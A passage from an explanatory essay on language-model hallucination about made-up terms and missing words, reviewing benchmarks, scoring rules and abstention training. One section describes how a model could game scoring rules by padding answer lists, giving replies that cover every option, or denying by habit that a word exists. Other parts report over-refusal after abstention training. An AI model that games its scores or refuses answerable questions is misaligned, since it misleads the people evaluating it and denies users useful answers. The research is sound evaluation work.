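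Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole set. Their average hallucination rate was 33.4% when asked what an item meant and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Rates on the meaning question ranged from 11.0% to 86.7%. Without the worst model, Gemma 3 12B, the averages drop to 22.8% and 10.2%, but the first is still about twice the second.

More models answered questions about a subset of 1,060 terms:

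| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it emerge? | Where did it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six open models | 16.0% | 36.0% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6.3% of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, but it explained 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. So it explained at least 35% of the terms without having accepted them as real in a separate conversation. It also did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked for meanings, by a margin too large to be chance.

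Larger models weren't reliably better either. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9% of the terms, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B explained 26.4%. The gap between the two questions was especially wide for OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. At low reasoning effort, it accepted 4.1% of the terms and explained 54.8%.

The researchers also asked about the terms' etymology, uses and relation to other terms, and models fabricated more on these questions than on dates and places. The researchers suggest that this is because many different answers would sound plausible, which would also explain the high rate for meanings. The scoring may also contribute to the difference, because the researchers' finer classification lists a reply that a concept didn't start in any one place as a type of abstention, even though the reply treats the concept as real.

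Some of the "hallucinations" are also milder than the word suggests. One of the made-up terms is *levamisole dermatitis*. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a correct reading of the phrase. Only the implication that doctors use the term is false. On the other hand, some replies counted as abstentions contained false statements. The researchers read 64 of these replies and found false statements in 11, usually about a related concept.

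The researchers also tested real items to catch models that reject everything. The three open models that abstained most on made-up items also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Across models and questions, abstention on made-up items correlated strongly with abstention on rare real items (0.78), but much less strongly with abstention on common ones (0.31). The results are therefore probably informative about the obscure real terms that people look up.

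*PhantomBench* tested no flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its main results come from models without web search. The researchers noticed that commercial chatbots often search first and abstain when they find nothing. The researchers expect this approach to help less with rare terms that turn up a few results, and in languages with less material on the web.

### Google's explanations of made-up sayings

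In April 2025, people discovered that they could type any made-up saying into Google, followed by "meaning", and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the automatic answers at the top of the search results. The historian Greg Jenner tried "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, Google's answer was that the saying means you can't fool the same person a second time.

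The software developer Simon Willison made up the saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", and Google explained it as meaning that people can't stop a large, destructive event, however harmless or well-intentioned they are. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) called such explanations "fabricated but very confident".

Google told Android Authority that when a search is nonsensical or has a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant results in the little web content available. Google had met the same problem a year earlier with the query "How many rocks should I eat?", and discussed its bad answer in a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*. Practically nobody had searched for that before, and few websites discuss it seriously, a gap that Google calls a data void.

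People shared these examples because they were funny, so we can't use them to estimate how often fabrication occurs. Other chatbots may have done better. Some commenters on Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025) tried such phrases on ChatGPT or Claude and reported replies that the phrase wasn't established or that the model didn't know it.

The same discussion shows how hard it is to tell whether a saying is made up. One commenter wrote that AI was acting like a hogshead in the duckpond. Another asked a chatbot about the phrase, and it said the phrase described a clumsy person who doesn't fit in, like a large barrel making a mess of a small pond. The first commenter replied that a grandfather used to say this, with *hogshead* meaning a fool. The chatbot had come close to the meaning of a genuine family saying but had come up with the barrel explanation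 itself.

### How much does the premise matter?

Asking "What does X mean?" or adding "meaning" to a search assumes that X means something, while asking "Does X exist?" does not. People therefore often attribute the difference between 33.4% and 16.2% in *PhantomBench* to a false premise.

But the two questions also differ in that a model can just answer "no" when asked whether a term exists, but is expected to give a definition when asked what it means. A cleaner comparison would ask for a definition in both questions: "What does X mean?" and "Is X an established term, and if so, what does it mean?"

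Hosseini and colleagues tested six models on fake Persian idioms, using one question that asked whether an idiom was real and another that asked whether it was fake. Both are yes-or-no questions, so this test comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. On average, the models accepted 56% of the fakes as real with one wording and 23% with the other. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about which wording produced which rate, so the result shows that wording matters but not which wording is safer.

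"What is the word for X?" presupposes that such a word exists, just as a definition query normally presupposes that its term is real, and models may accept either premise just as readily. Nobody seems to have compared this wording with "Is there a word for X?" Because queries in both directions normally have a premise, it would give a reason to expect a difference between them only if it were harder to reject in one direction than in the other.

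Reverse queries may produce more confident fabrication. In a forward query about a made-up word, the unfamiliar word may itself help the model to abstain, but the description in a reverse query consists of ordinary words. A little evidence from *PhantomBench* fits this explanation. Models fabricated slightly more often about items that looked more natural to a language model, with a correlation of about 0.2.

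### Other reasons to expect a difference

Calderon and colleagues found that models also tend to do worse on reverse questions about facts they have stored. A model that can't recall the right word has more chances to give a wrong one. This applies only when a right word exists. Otherwise, the risk of fabrication depends on whether the model notices that there is no word to recall.

But a definition is easier to make up than a word, because almost any fluent sentence can pass as the meaning of an unknown term. In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 define made-up words. It defined *perdetry*, for example, as an instance of inventing words, especially as a hobby. They showed people two words and two definitions and asked which belonged together. For pairs of made-up nouns, people chose GPT-3's pairing 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For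 pairs of rare real nouns with dictionary definitions, they chose correctly 80% of the time. The invented definitions fit their words almost as well as the real ones did, so a user can't reliably tell them apart by fit.

In another test, Malkin and colleagues took 20 words that people had coined and compared the coiner's definition of each with one from GPT-3. People preferred GPT-3's in 40% of cases. Their favourite was its definition of *backmasking* as disguising messages in recordings. But *backmasking* is an established word for hiding backward messages in music and was probably in GPT-3's training data, so the definition was not entirely invented.

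Making up a convincing word for a given meaning is harder than making up a definition for a given word, but models do it well, as the Korean coinages showed. Nearly every reverse query has a real word that almost fits, which is a bigger obstacle to invention. In the Persian test, for example, many of the wrong answers were real idioms.

A user with a dictionary canDetect a real word given for the wrong meaning more easily than an invented word. Reverse queries could therefore produce more mistakes than definition queries but do less harm, if most of the mistakes were real words and users looked them up.

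The counterpart to misnaming in forward queries is explaining a different term without mentioning the switch. When asked about the made-up term *deathinducing excitation*, one model explained the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. The user may not notice, because the explanation is true and the name looks nearly the same. *PhantomBench* has no reliable count of these cases.

### A term without a meaning and a meaning without a term

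Made-up terms in definition queries and lexical gaps in reverse queries differ in ways that affect any comparison between them.

Many meanings have no word, because any language has words for only a small share of the situations and feelings people can describe. When a user asks for a word that doesn't exist, a model can still help by offering a phrase, a loanword or a coinage labelled as such. It is more unusual for a user to ask about a term that has no meaning. Someone who does so has usually misread or misremembered something, fallen for a joke, or copied the term from another chatbot. The model then has no meaning to supply, and the most helpful reply is often to suggest the term the user was looking for.

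The two kinds of query are probably not equally common either. People usually meet a term somewhere before they ask what it means, so most of the terms they ask about exist. A meaning can come straight from the user's own head, with no sign that anyone has named it. This matters because the number of fabrications in everyday use depends on two things:

fabrications per query ≈ share of queries with no answer × fabrication rate on those queries

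Reverse queries can produce more fabrications overall even if a model is less likely to fabricate about an unnamed meaning than about a made-up term. Suppose that 2% of definition queries ask about made-up terms and that the model fabricates on 40% of them, which makes 0.8 fabrications per hundred definition queries. Suppose also that 20% of reverse queries describe meanings that have no word and that the model fabricates on only 10% of them. That makes 2 per hundred reverse queries, more than twice as many. These invented figures leave out fabrications on queries that do have an answer.

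Nobody seems to have published the true shares. A company that runs a chatbot could estimate them by having lexicographers check a random sample of real queries in each direction.

### Why the published rates can't be compared

It is easy to find a percentage for each direction, but the percentages measure different things.

| Test | Direction | Items | Can a model abstain? | What the rate counts | Rate |
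|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhantomBench* | Forward | Terms and names that don't exist | Yes | Every reply that doesn't abstain | 33.4% on average |
| Kim and colleagues | Forward | Real new Korean words | Yes, but it counts as wrong | Everything except an exact definition | 42.5% for older words and 80.5% for newer ones (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Reverse | Meanings of real Persian idioms | No | Idioms that don't exist, and literal phrases | 15–69.5% |
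| Xia and colleagues | Reverse | Definitions of real English words | No | Words missed in all 21 attempts | 15–29% |

Neither reverse test shows what a model does when a meaning has no name. The Persian prompt also stated that a valid idiom existed, which is a stronger premise than that of "What does X mean?"

In the Korean test, the older words date from before the model's training cutoff and the newer ones from after it. A real word coined after the cutoff may be as unfamiliar to the model as a made-up one, so the newer words could have been a good test of forward fabrication. But the scoring doesn't distinguish a model that abstains on every unknown word from one that invents a meaning for each.

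Comparing related models across the two tests does not show which type of query is worse, because the models differ in size and the tests differ in language, items and scoring. The comparisons also point in opposite directions. Gemma 3 12B explained 87% of the made-up terms in *PhantomBench*, while the larger Gemma 3 27B gave hallucinated idioms for 39.5% of the Persian meanings, which would suggest that forward queries are much worse. Qwen 3 8B explained 9% of the made-up terms, while the much larger Qwen3-235B gave hallucinated idioms for 69.5% of the Persian meanings, which would suggest the opposite.

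Xia and colleagues tested the same words in both directions, and their models could define most of the words that they had recognised but failed to name. This is the best evidence that reverse queries are harder when a word exists, but it overstates the difference because the researchers chose only words that the models had failed to name. A fair comparison would also count the words that a model can name but not define. The study also didn't separate wrong answers that were real words from those that were invented.

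### Are the fabrications more confident?

When a word exists for the meaning described, a reverse query probably produces more wrong answers than a definition query. It is unknown whether reverse queries also produce more fabrications, or whether those fabrications are more confident in any of the three senses of "confident".

In the first sense, a confident fabrication is one worded without hedges. *PhantomBench* counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough doubt, so its 33.4% fabrication rate is close to a rate of unhedged fabrication. The reverse tests have no comparable figure, because their prompts left no room for *probably* or *I think*. A bare answer in these tests doesn't show that the model would sound equally sure in an ordinary conversation.

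Results on stated confidence cover only reverse queries and similar tasks, where the models' ratings were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Those tests used only terms that exist, and *PhantomBench* didn't collect confidence ratings, so there are no other ratings to compare these with.

*PhantomBench* reports no measure of computed confidence, the third sense, comparable to the agreement between samples that Xia and colleagues measured. Even if it did, the two would be hard to compare, because two samples of a one-word answer can easily be identical, while two definitions with the same meaning will nearly always differ in wording. Unless researchers first group the definitions by meaning, reverse answers will look more confident merely because they are shorter.

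### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment needs forward and reverse queries, each with and without an established answer. It also needs two wordings, one that takes an answer for granted and one that doesn't. That makes eight kinds of query. (*Cardrue* is made up, and English has no established word for the guilt in the last row, as far as anyone can tell without the checks described below.)

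| Direction | Answer exists? | Wording with a premise | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | What does *aglet* mean? | Is *aglet* an established word? If so, what does it mean? |
| Forward | No | What does *cardrue* mean? | Is *cardrue* an established word? If so, what does it mean? |
| Reverse | Yes | What is the word for the plastic tip of a shoelace? | Is there an established word for the plastic tip of a shoelace? If so, what is it? |
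| Reverse | No | What is the word for the guilt of throwing away a greeting card? | Is there an established word for the guilt of throwing away a greeting card? If so, what is it? |

When a word for the meaning exists, researchers can test both definition and reverse queries with the same word and meaning, in separate conversations. These items measure how often a model misses a real word and how often it wrongly claims that none exists.

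Questions with no correct answer can be paired across the two directions, though they can't be identical. Researchers would start with a meaning that has no word, then coin one for it. The reverse query would give the meaning and ask for the word, and the forward query would give the coined word and ask for its meaning. Some coined words should have parts that suggest the meaning and others should not, to show whether models fabricate more when they can guess from the parts. A guess that matches the intended meaning is still a fabrication if the model presents it as established, since nobody uses the word.

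Jung and colleagues' strict definition of a lexical gap is unsuitable for choosing the meanings, because a meaning with a fixed phrase, such as *bucket list*, has a good answer. Lexicographers would have to search for the meanings and the coinages, and read the examples they found. The researchers should keep the items off the web until the tests are over, or later models may learn the answers from online discussion.

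Each query should come in several wordings, since even a careful paraphrase can change how often models fabricate. When Hosseini and colleagues paraphrased their meanings, the share of hallucinated idioms changed by up to about six percentage points. The first round should run without web search, to measure what the models do unaided, and the second with it, because many people use chatbots that search.

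For reverse queries, the scoring should separate misnaming from invention, and both from descriptive phrases and labelled coinages. For forward queries, it should separate invented meanings from explanations of a different real term. It should also record any false etymology or source the model adds. Fluent speakers should do the sorting, because model judges are unreliable at it.

Confidence needs three separate measures: how strongly the wording is hedged, how confident the model says it is, as a percentage, when asked, and how often repeated answers agree in meaning. The main result should be the share of all queries that lead to an unhedged fabrication, because looking only at the fabrications could mislead. Suppose 100 definition queries produce 40 fabrications, 20 of them unhedged, and 100 reverse queries produce 10 fabrications, 9 of them unhedged. A reverse fabrication is then more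 likely to be unhedged (90% against 50%), but a definition query is more than twice as likely to produce an unhedged fabrication (20% against 9%).

The number of items depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that the true fabrication rate is 33.4% in one direction, the average in *PhantomBench*, and 43.4% in the other. The usual aims are an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, in either direction. The number of items needed for each direction is then

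*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With the two rates filled in,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.222 + 0.246) / 0.01 ≈ 370

Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 370 made-up terms and 370 unnamed meanings, and each model has to answer all of them. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,440 of each. Testing whether the premise adds ten points more in one direction than in the other would take about 740 items for each combination of direction and wording, if every combination had its own items. Using the same items for both wordings, and pairing the terms with the meanings, should reduce these numbers somewhat. Asking about one item 20 times doesn't replace asking about 20 items, because the answers to a single item tend to be alike.

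Unnamed meanings are harder to find than made-up terms, which researchers can invent in any quantity. The kinship research covers 198 concepts, but English has words for some of them. The Korean–English emotion data add 19 Korean words with no single-word English equivalent, though English may have a fixed phrase for some of those. Even if all of these were suitable, researchers testing models in English would need to find more than 150 other meanings and check that nobody has named them.

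## How should abstention training treat queries with no good single answer?

Developers can train a model to abstain by changing how they score its answers. Most such methods assume that a question has exactly one right answer or none, but many reverse queries don't fit this. *Stench*, *stink* and *reek* can all be right for "a strong, unpleasant smell", and when a meaning has no word, a descriptive phrase still helps the user.

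### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

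They propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile only when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*, so *p* must be greater than *t*.

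The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The paper lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which doesn't match its formula. A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, also deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be as cautious as the penalty requires. If every question includes its threshold, one model can do best on all of them.

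### Scoring a list of words

The threshold rule scores a single answer. In an invented example, a user describes a feeling and a model comes up with three words, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. There is a 0.2 probability that no word exists. With a threshold of 0.75, the best single word has an expected score of −1.4, so the model should abstain. But then the user never sees the three-word list, which has an 80% chance of containing the right word.

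A small change lets the rule score lists. A list that contains the right word gets 1 point, minus 0.1 for each candidate after the first, and a list without it loses 3 points.

| Reply | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable word | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 | −1.40 |
| The two most probable words | 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 3 | −0.27 |
| All three words | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 | +0.04 |
| "I know of no word for that" | | 0 |
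| "There is no word for that" | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 | −2.20 |

The full list scores slightly higher than abstaining. If the penalty for each extra candidate were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the list would score −0.04 and the model should abstain, so the result depends heavily on the penalty someone chooses.

Classifiers that can return a set of answers raise the same problem. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) describes ways to score a set that contains the right answer, based on *s*, the number of answers in the set. Precision gives 1/*s*, recall gives full credit at any size, and the F₁ score gives 2/(1 + *s*). For the three words above, with no deduction for a miss, the expected score is highest for one word under precision (0.40), two under F₁ (0.47) and all three under recall (0.80).

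*Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) presents a more recent variant that also allows different amounts of credit for different members of a set. A near-synonym in the wrong tone could then receive partial credit.

When several words are all good answers, the problem is usually an incomplete answer key. If the key for a bad smell lists only *stench*, a model that divides its confidence among *stench*, *stink* and *reek* should abstain under the threshold rule, but it should answer if the key lists all three.

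*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images and documents, instead counts abstention as correct both when no valid answer exists and when several answers are equally defensible, because committing to one would be unjustified. That makes sense for a blurred figure in a chart, but someone who asks for a word for a bad smell would be puzzled to get none when several would fit.

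The threshold rule also penalizes *ferrule* and *cordicule* equally, though a user can catch the first error with a dictionary. A developer could deduct 3 points for a real word with the wrong meaning and 9 for an invented word. Suppose the model has a candidate with an 80% chance of being right. If the candidate, when wrong, would be a real word with another meaning, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the model should give it. If it would be an invented word, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model should not give it.

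### How a model could game the score

Training finds whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that nobody intended. Under the list rule, padding pays. Suppose the model adds a fourth word with a 5% chance of being right, which lowers the chance of a miss from 20% to 15%. The list now scores

0.85 × 0.7 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.145

which is more than the three-word list scored. A higher charge per word would discourage padding, but it would also make the useful three-word list score worse than abstaining. A limit of three or four words is simpler.

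A list can also earn points despite containing an invented word. *Aglet*, *ferrule* and *cordicule* would together earn 0.8 points for the shoelace query, although *cordicule* doesn't exist. The rule should deduct points for every invented term on a list, even if the list also includes the right word.

A model could also learn a reply that is never wrong, such as "It may be A, B or C, or there may be no word". If "no word" counts as a fourth candidate, this reply covers every possibility in the example and earns 0.7 points. Replies of this form would score well on almost any query, so a developer who wants to allow them should require a probability for each option and score those probabilities.

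A model can also learn to deny by habit that a word exists. If a correct denial earns a full point, the threshold is 0.75, and more than three-quarters of the training items are lexical gaps, the model can gain by denying every time.

### Target answers for the four situations

A scoring rule needs to reward particular replies. Here is a constructed target for each situation behind "What is the word for X?"

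| Situation | Meaning | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| One established term | The plastic tip of a shoelace | "An aglet." |
| Several established terms | A bad smell | "*Stench*, *stink* or *reek*. *Stink* is the most informal." |
| No established term | The parents of your child's husband or wife | "I don't know of an everyday English word. You can say 'my son-in-law's parents'. Spanish has *consuegros*." |
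| A mistaken description | The fear of heights that makes the room spin | "Those are two things. *Acrophobia* is the fear and *vertigo* is the spinning." |

If a mistaken description still picks out one word, as with the eight-legged "insect", the model should give the word and briefly mention the mistake. Often the model can't tell which situation it is in. It can then name the closest word it knows, explain what that word means and add that there may be a better one.

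The reply for the missing kinship word both abstains and helps. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a reply partial abstention when it abstains but also attempts an answer, and full abstention when it makes no attempt. When the researchers steered five models towards abstaining, four abstained fully in 83–97% of cases. Qwen 3.5 did so in 28% and abstained partially in 60%. Pushing a model to abstain can therefore remove the helpful part of the reply, unless the score rewards that part separately.

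The wording of the target response matters too, because a user who reads "there is no word" instead of "I know of no word" will probably stop looking, even if a word exists.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test around this distinction in *DeclineCraft*, using the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items. The models could search wiki pages from before April 2025, but 300 of the questions were about later additions. One such question was how much protection copper horse armor gives (4 points).

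Gemma 4 31B replied that its pages listed only other materials and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists. Qwen3 32B replied that the armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and gives 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without search, made up a figure of 8. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention. They would reject Qwen's denial even if it had been true, because the model could not verify it.

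People coin new words after a model's training ends, just as games add new items. Like a careful lexicographer, a model should say "there is no word" only if it has a record that the language lacks one. Even that record can go out of date, so "as far as I know" is usually worth adding.

### When to offer a new word

A model that can't find an existing word can tell the user so and then offer to coin one. A coined word is most useful when the user asked for something new or needs a short name for something they will mention often. A novelist or a team naming a feature of its own software may want one. A translator of a patent or a medical report normally won't want a coined word, because readers will take it for an established term and look it up.

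When a model coins a word, it must say so, in the same sentence if possible. The user may still paste only the word into a document, where it looks like any other, so the model can suggest defining it at its first use, as writers do with new technical terms. The model should also check whether the word already exists with another meaning, and any etymology it gives should include only the parts it used to form the word.

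When the user hasn't asked for a coined word, offering one that is labelled as a coinage should score about the same as abstaining. If it scored higher, a model with only partial recall of *aglet* would do better to coin *lace tip* than to risk the real word. If it were penalised as heavily as an unlabelled invention, the model would gain nothing from adding the label.

### What training has achieved

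Thakur and colleagues describe R-Tuning, a 2024 method, as an early attempt to train models to acknowledge gaps in their stored knowledge. Later work showed that another kind of training had the opposite effect.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models abstained hardly better than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but not in their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite, correct answers cause this. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though the researchers doubt that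 it fixes the underlying weakness.

Later studies mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their ordinary versions and also traces the weakness to reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort. The six models tested abstained far less often when an instruction could refer to several objects (2.6%) than when the object was missing (41.3%).

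Thakur and colleagues also found that, without search, turning on thinking made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit ignorance, and none more likely. Where models stopped admitting ignorance, they mostly denied that the item existed instead.

Thinking may both help and harm on reverse queries. Calderon and colleagues showed that it made GPT-5 much better at recalling facts in the reverse direction, but a model that has learned to always finish with an answer may give one even when no word exists.

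Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for an error. This is equivalent to the threshold rule, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). TruthRL sets *λ* to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of *λ*. The 2026 paper instead proposes a method that gives finer control over the threshold, and reports that it largely preserves the model's general abilities.

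The results of abstention training depend on the size of the reward for abstaining. In experiments that included competition mathematics, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Another approach has the model state its confidence and scores the number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

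*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer at 10% scores −0.01. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p* itself, which gives an expected reward of *p*². A model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong just to state its confidence accurately.

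But abstaining is never the best choice under this reward, because *p*² is above zero for any answer with some chance of being right. A model could invent *cordicule*, give it 5% confidence, and lose almost no reward, even though it has still fabricated a word.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to lists. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers with a confidence for each, and rewarded every correct one. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, their measure of correct answers per list was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer. Accuracy for a single diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. Both comparisons are for the versions trained without the confidence reward. Asking the single-answer model for a list worked less well than training a model to give lists.

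Two details of this method would cause problems when the query asks for a word. The model always had to give three answers, so a query about the tip of a shoelace would get *aglet* and two fillers. And on trivia questions with missing information, the three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A model that did the same with words would assign no probability to the possibility that no word exists. It might help to add "no established word" as an option with its own confidence, and letting the number of answers vary would remove the need for fillers.

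All these methods risk making a model refuse questions it could answer. A model that refuses everything makes no mistakes, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Thakur and colleagues measured this problem in three small models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Other models correctly answered some of the questions it skipped. The training had made the models more cautious but no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

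### How often current models guess

The most recent figures come from a general knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

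A model with a high rate can still get many answers right. The firm's overall scores fit a rule that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is the threshold rule at 0.5. We can use the published scores and rates to estimate how three models would do at other thresholds.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at *t* = 0 | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
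| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first with no penalty for errors and last with a penalty of 3 points per error. The estimates assume that the penalty wouldn't change a model's behaviour, but a model told about it might guess less.

The lowest rate doesn't indicate the best model either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' undated *All evaluations* leaderboard, at 1%.

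A model that is cautious on one test may not be cautious on another. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The Gemini models rarely guessed in the general-knowledge test but were among the least cautious here, though the two tests may have used different versions.

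When the researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. How often a model abstained therefore depended much more on which model it was than on whether a right answer was available. Developers who want a model to abstain well on reverse queries will have to test it on such queries.

### What to train on

Training items for reverse queries should cover all four situations. Dictionaries supply words with one definition and, if someone merges the synonyms, definitions with several valid words. Mixed-up descriptions are easy to make by combining two definitions. Databases of recorded gaps supply meanings without a word, though someone should first remove any that have a fixed phrase like *bucket list*. Most of these gaps concern family relations, so a model trained on them could learn only that odd questions about relatives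 have no answer.

One remedy is to pair each gap with a similar meaning that has a word. For example, English has the word *parents-in-law* for "the parents of your husband or wife", but no everyday word for "the parents of your child's husband or wife". The two descriptions are so alike that a model can't separate them by style. Similarly, Thakur and colleagues produced their answerable and unanswerable game questions with the same procedure, chose the question-writing model whose two sets were hardest to tell apart by wording, and removed clues such as *new* and *recently*.

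Rare words also raise the question of whether to train the model to produce the word or to say that it doesn't know one. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. A developer could test whether the model can already produce the word, then train it to answer with the word if it can, a list if it usually gets close, and "I know of no word" if it never gets close. That last answer is true even when a word exists.

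*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* asks whether training works better than withholding answers below a certain confidence, whether the model responds to thresholds it didn't see in training, and whether the improvement holds on a different dataset. These questions would also suit abstention training for word queries, where the last could mean training on words for kinship and testing on words for emotions or tools.

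### Checking a word before giving it

A chatbot can also check a word before showing it to the user. The most direct check is to look it up, first in a dictionary and then on the web, counting only pages that use the word.

In the Minecraft test, a single search raised the average rate at which models admitted ignorance from 17.1% to 56.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. But when Thakur and colleagues let the models search up to two more times, the rate of admitting ignorance fell to 46.4% and accuracy barely changed. One model had correctly abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a page on Magma Cubes and answered from that. A chatbot that keeps searching for a word that doesn't exist could similarly give a related word instead.

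Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

Another check is to ask the model what the proposed word means in a new conversation, without showing it the user's description, and compare its answer with that description. This should catch *ferrule*, which the model defines as a cap for a stick. The check is less likely to catch invented terms. *PhantomBench* showed that models often explain made-up terms, and a model would give the right meaning for a transparent coinage such as *lace tip*. Asking first whether the word is established should catch more of these.

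The chatbot can also ask the model several times and check whether the answers agree. *Second Guess* (2026) describes a version for multiple-choice questions and small models. The model answers once, then answers again with "I don't know" added to the options, and any change in its answer counts as abstention. For a reverse query, the second question could be "Is there an established word for this, and if so, what is it?" But some inventions recur every time, as the made-up software packages did. A change from *stench* to *reek* doesn't suggest fabrication, so the chatbot would have to compare meanings as well as spellings.

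Every check also rejects some real words. Suppose a check stops 80% of invented words and 5% of real ones (these figures are also hypothetical). If 10 in every 100 proposed words are invented, it stops 8 of them and loses 4 or 5 real words. If only 1 in 100 is invented, it loses about six real words for each invented one it stops. To lose fewer real words, the chatbot can show a word that fails the check with a warning that it couldn't confirm it.

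### Does caution withhold useful guesses?

Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue may want guesses, even poor ones. They will reject most wrong words at once, and a related word may help them find the right one, as in Meyer and Bock's experiment. A model that withholds a word with a 40% chance of being right doesn't help this person.

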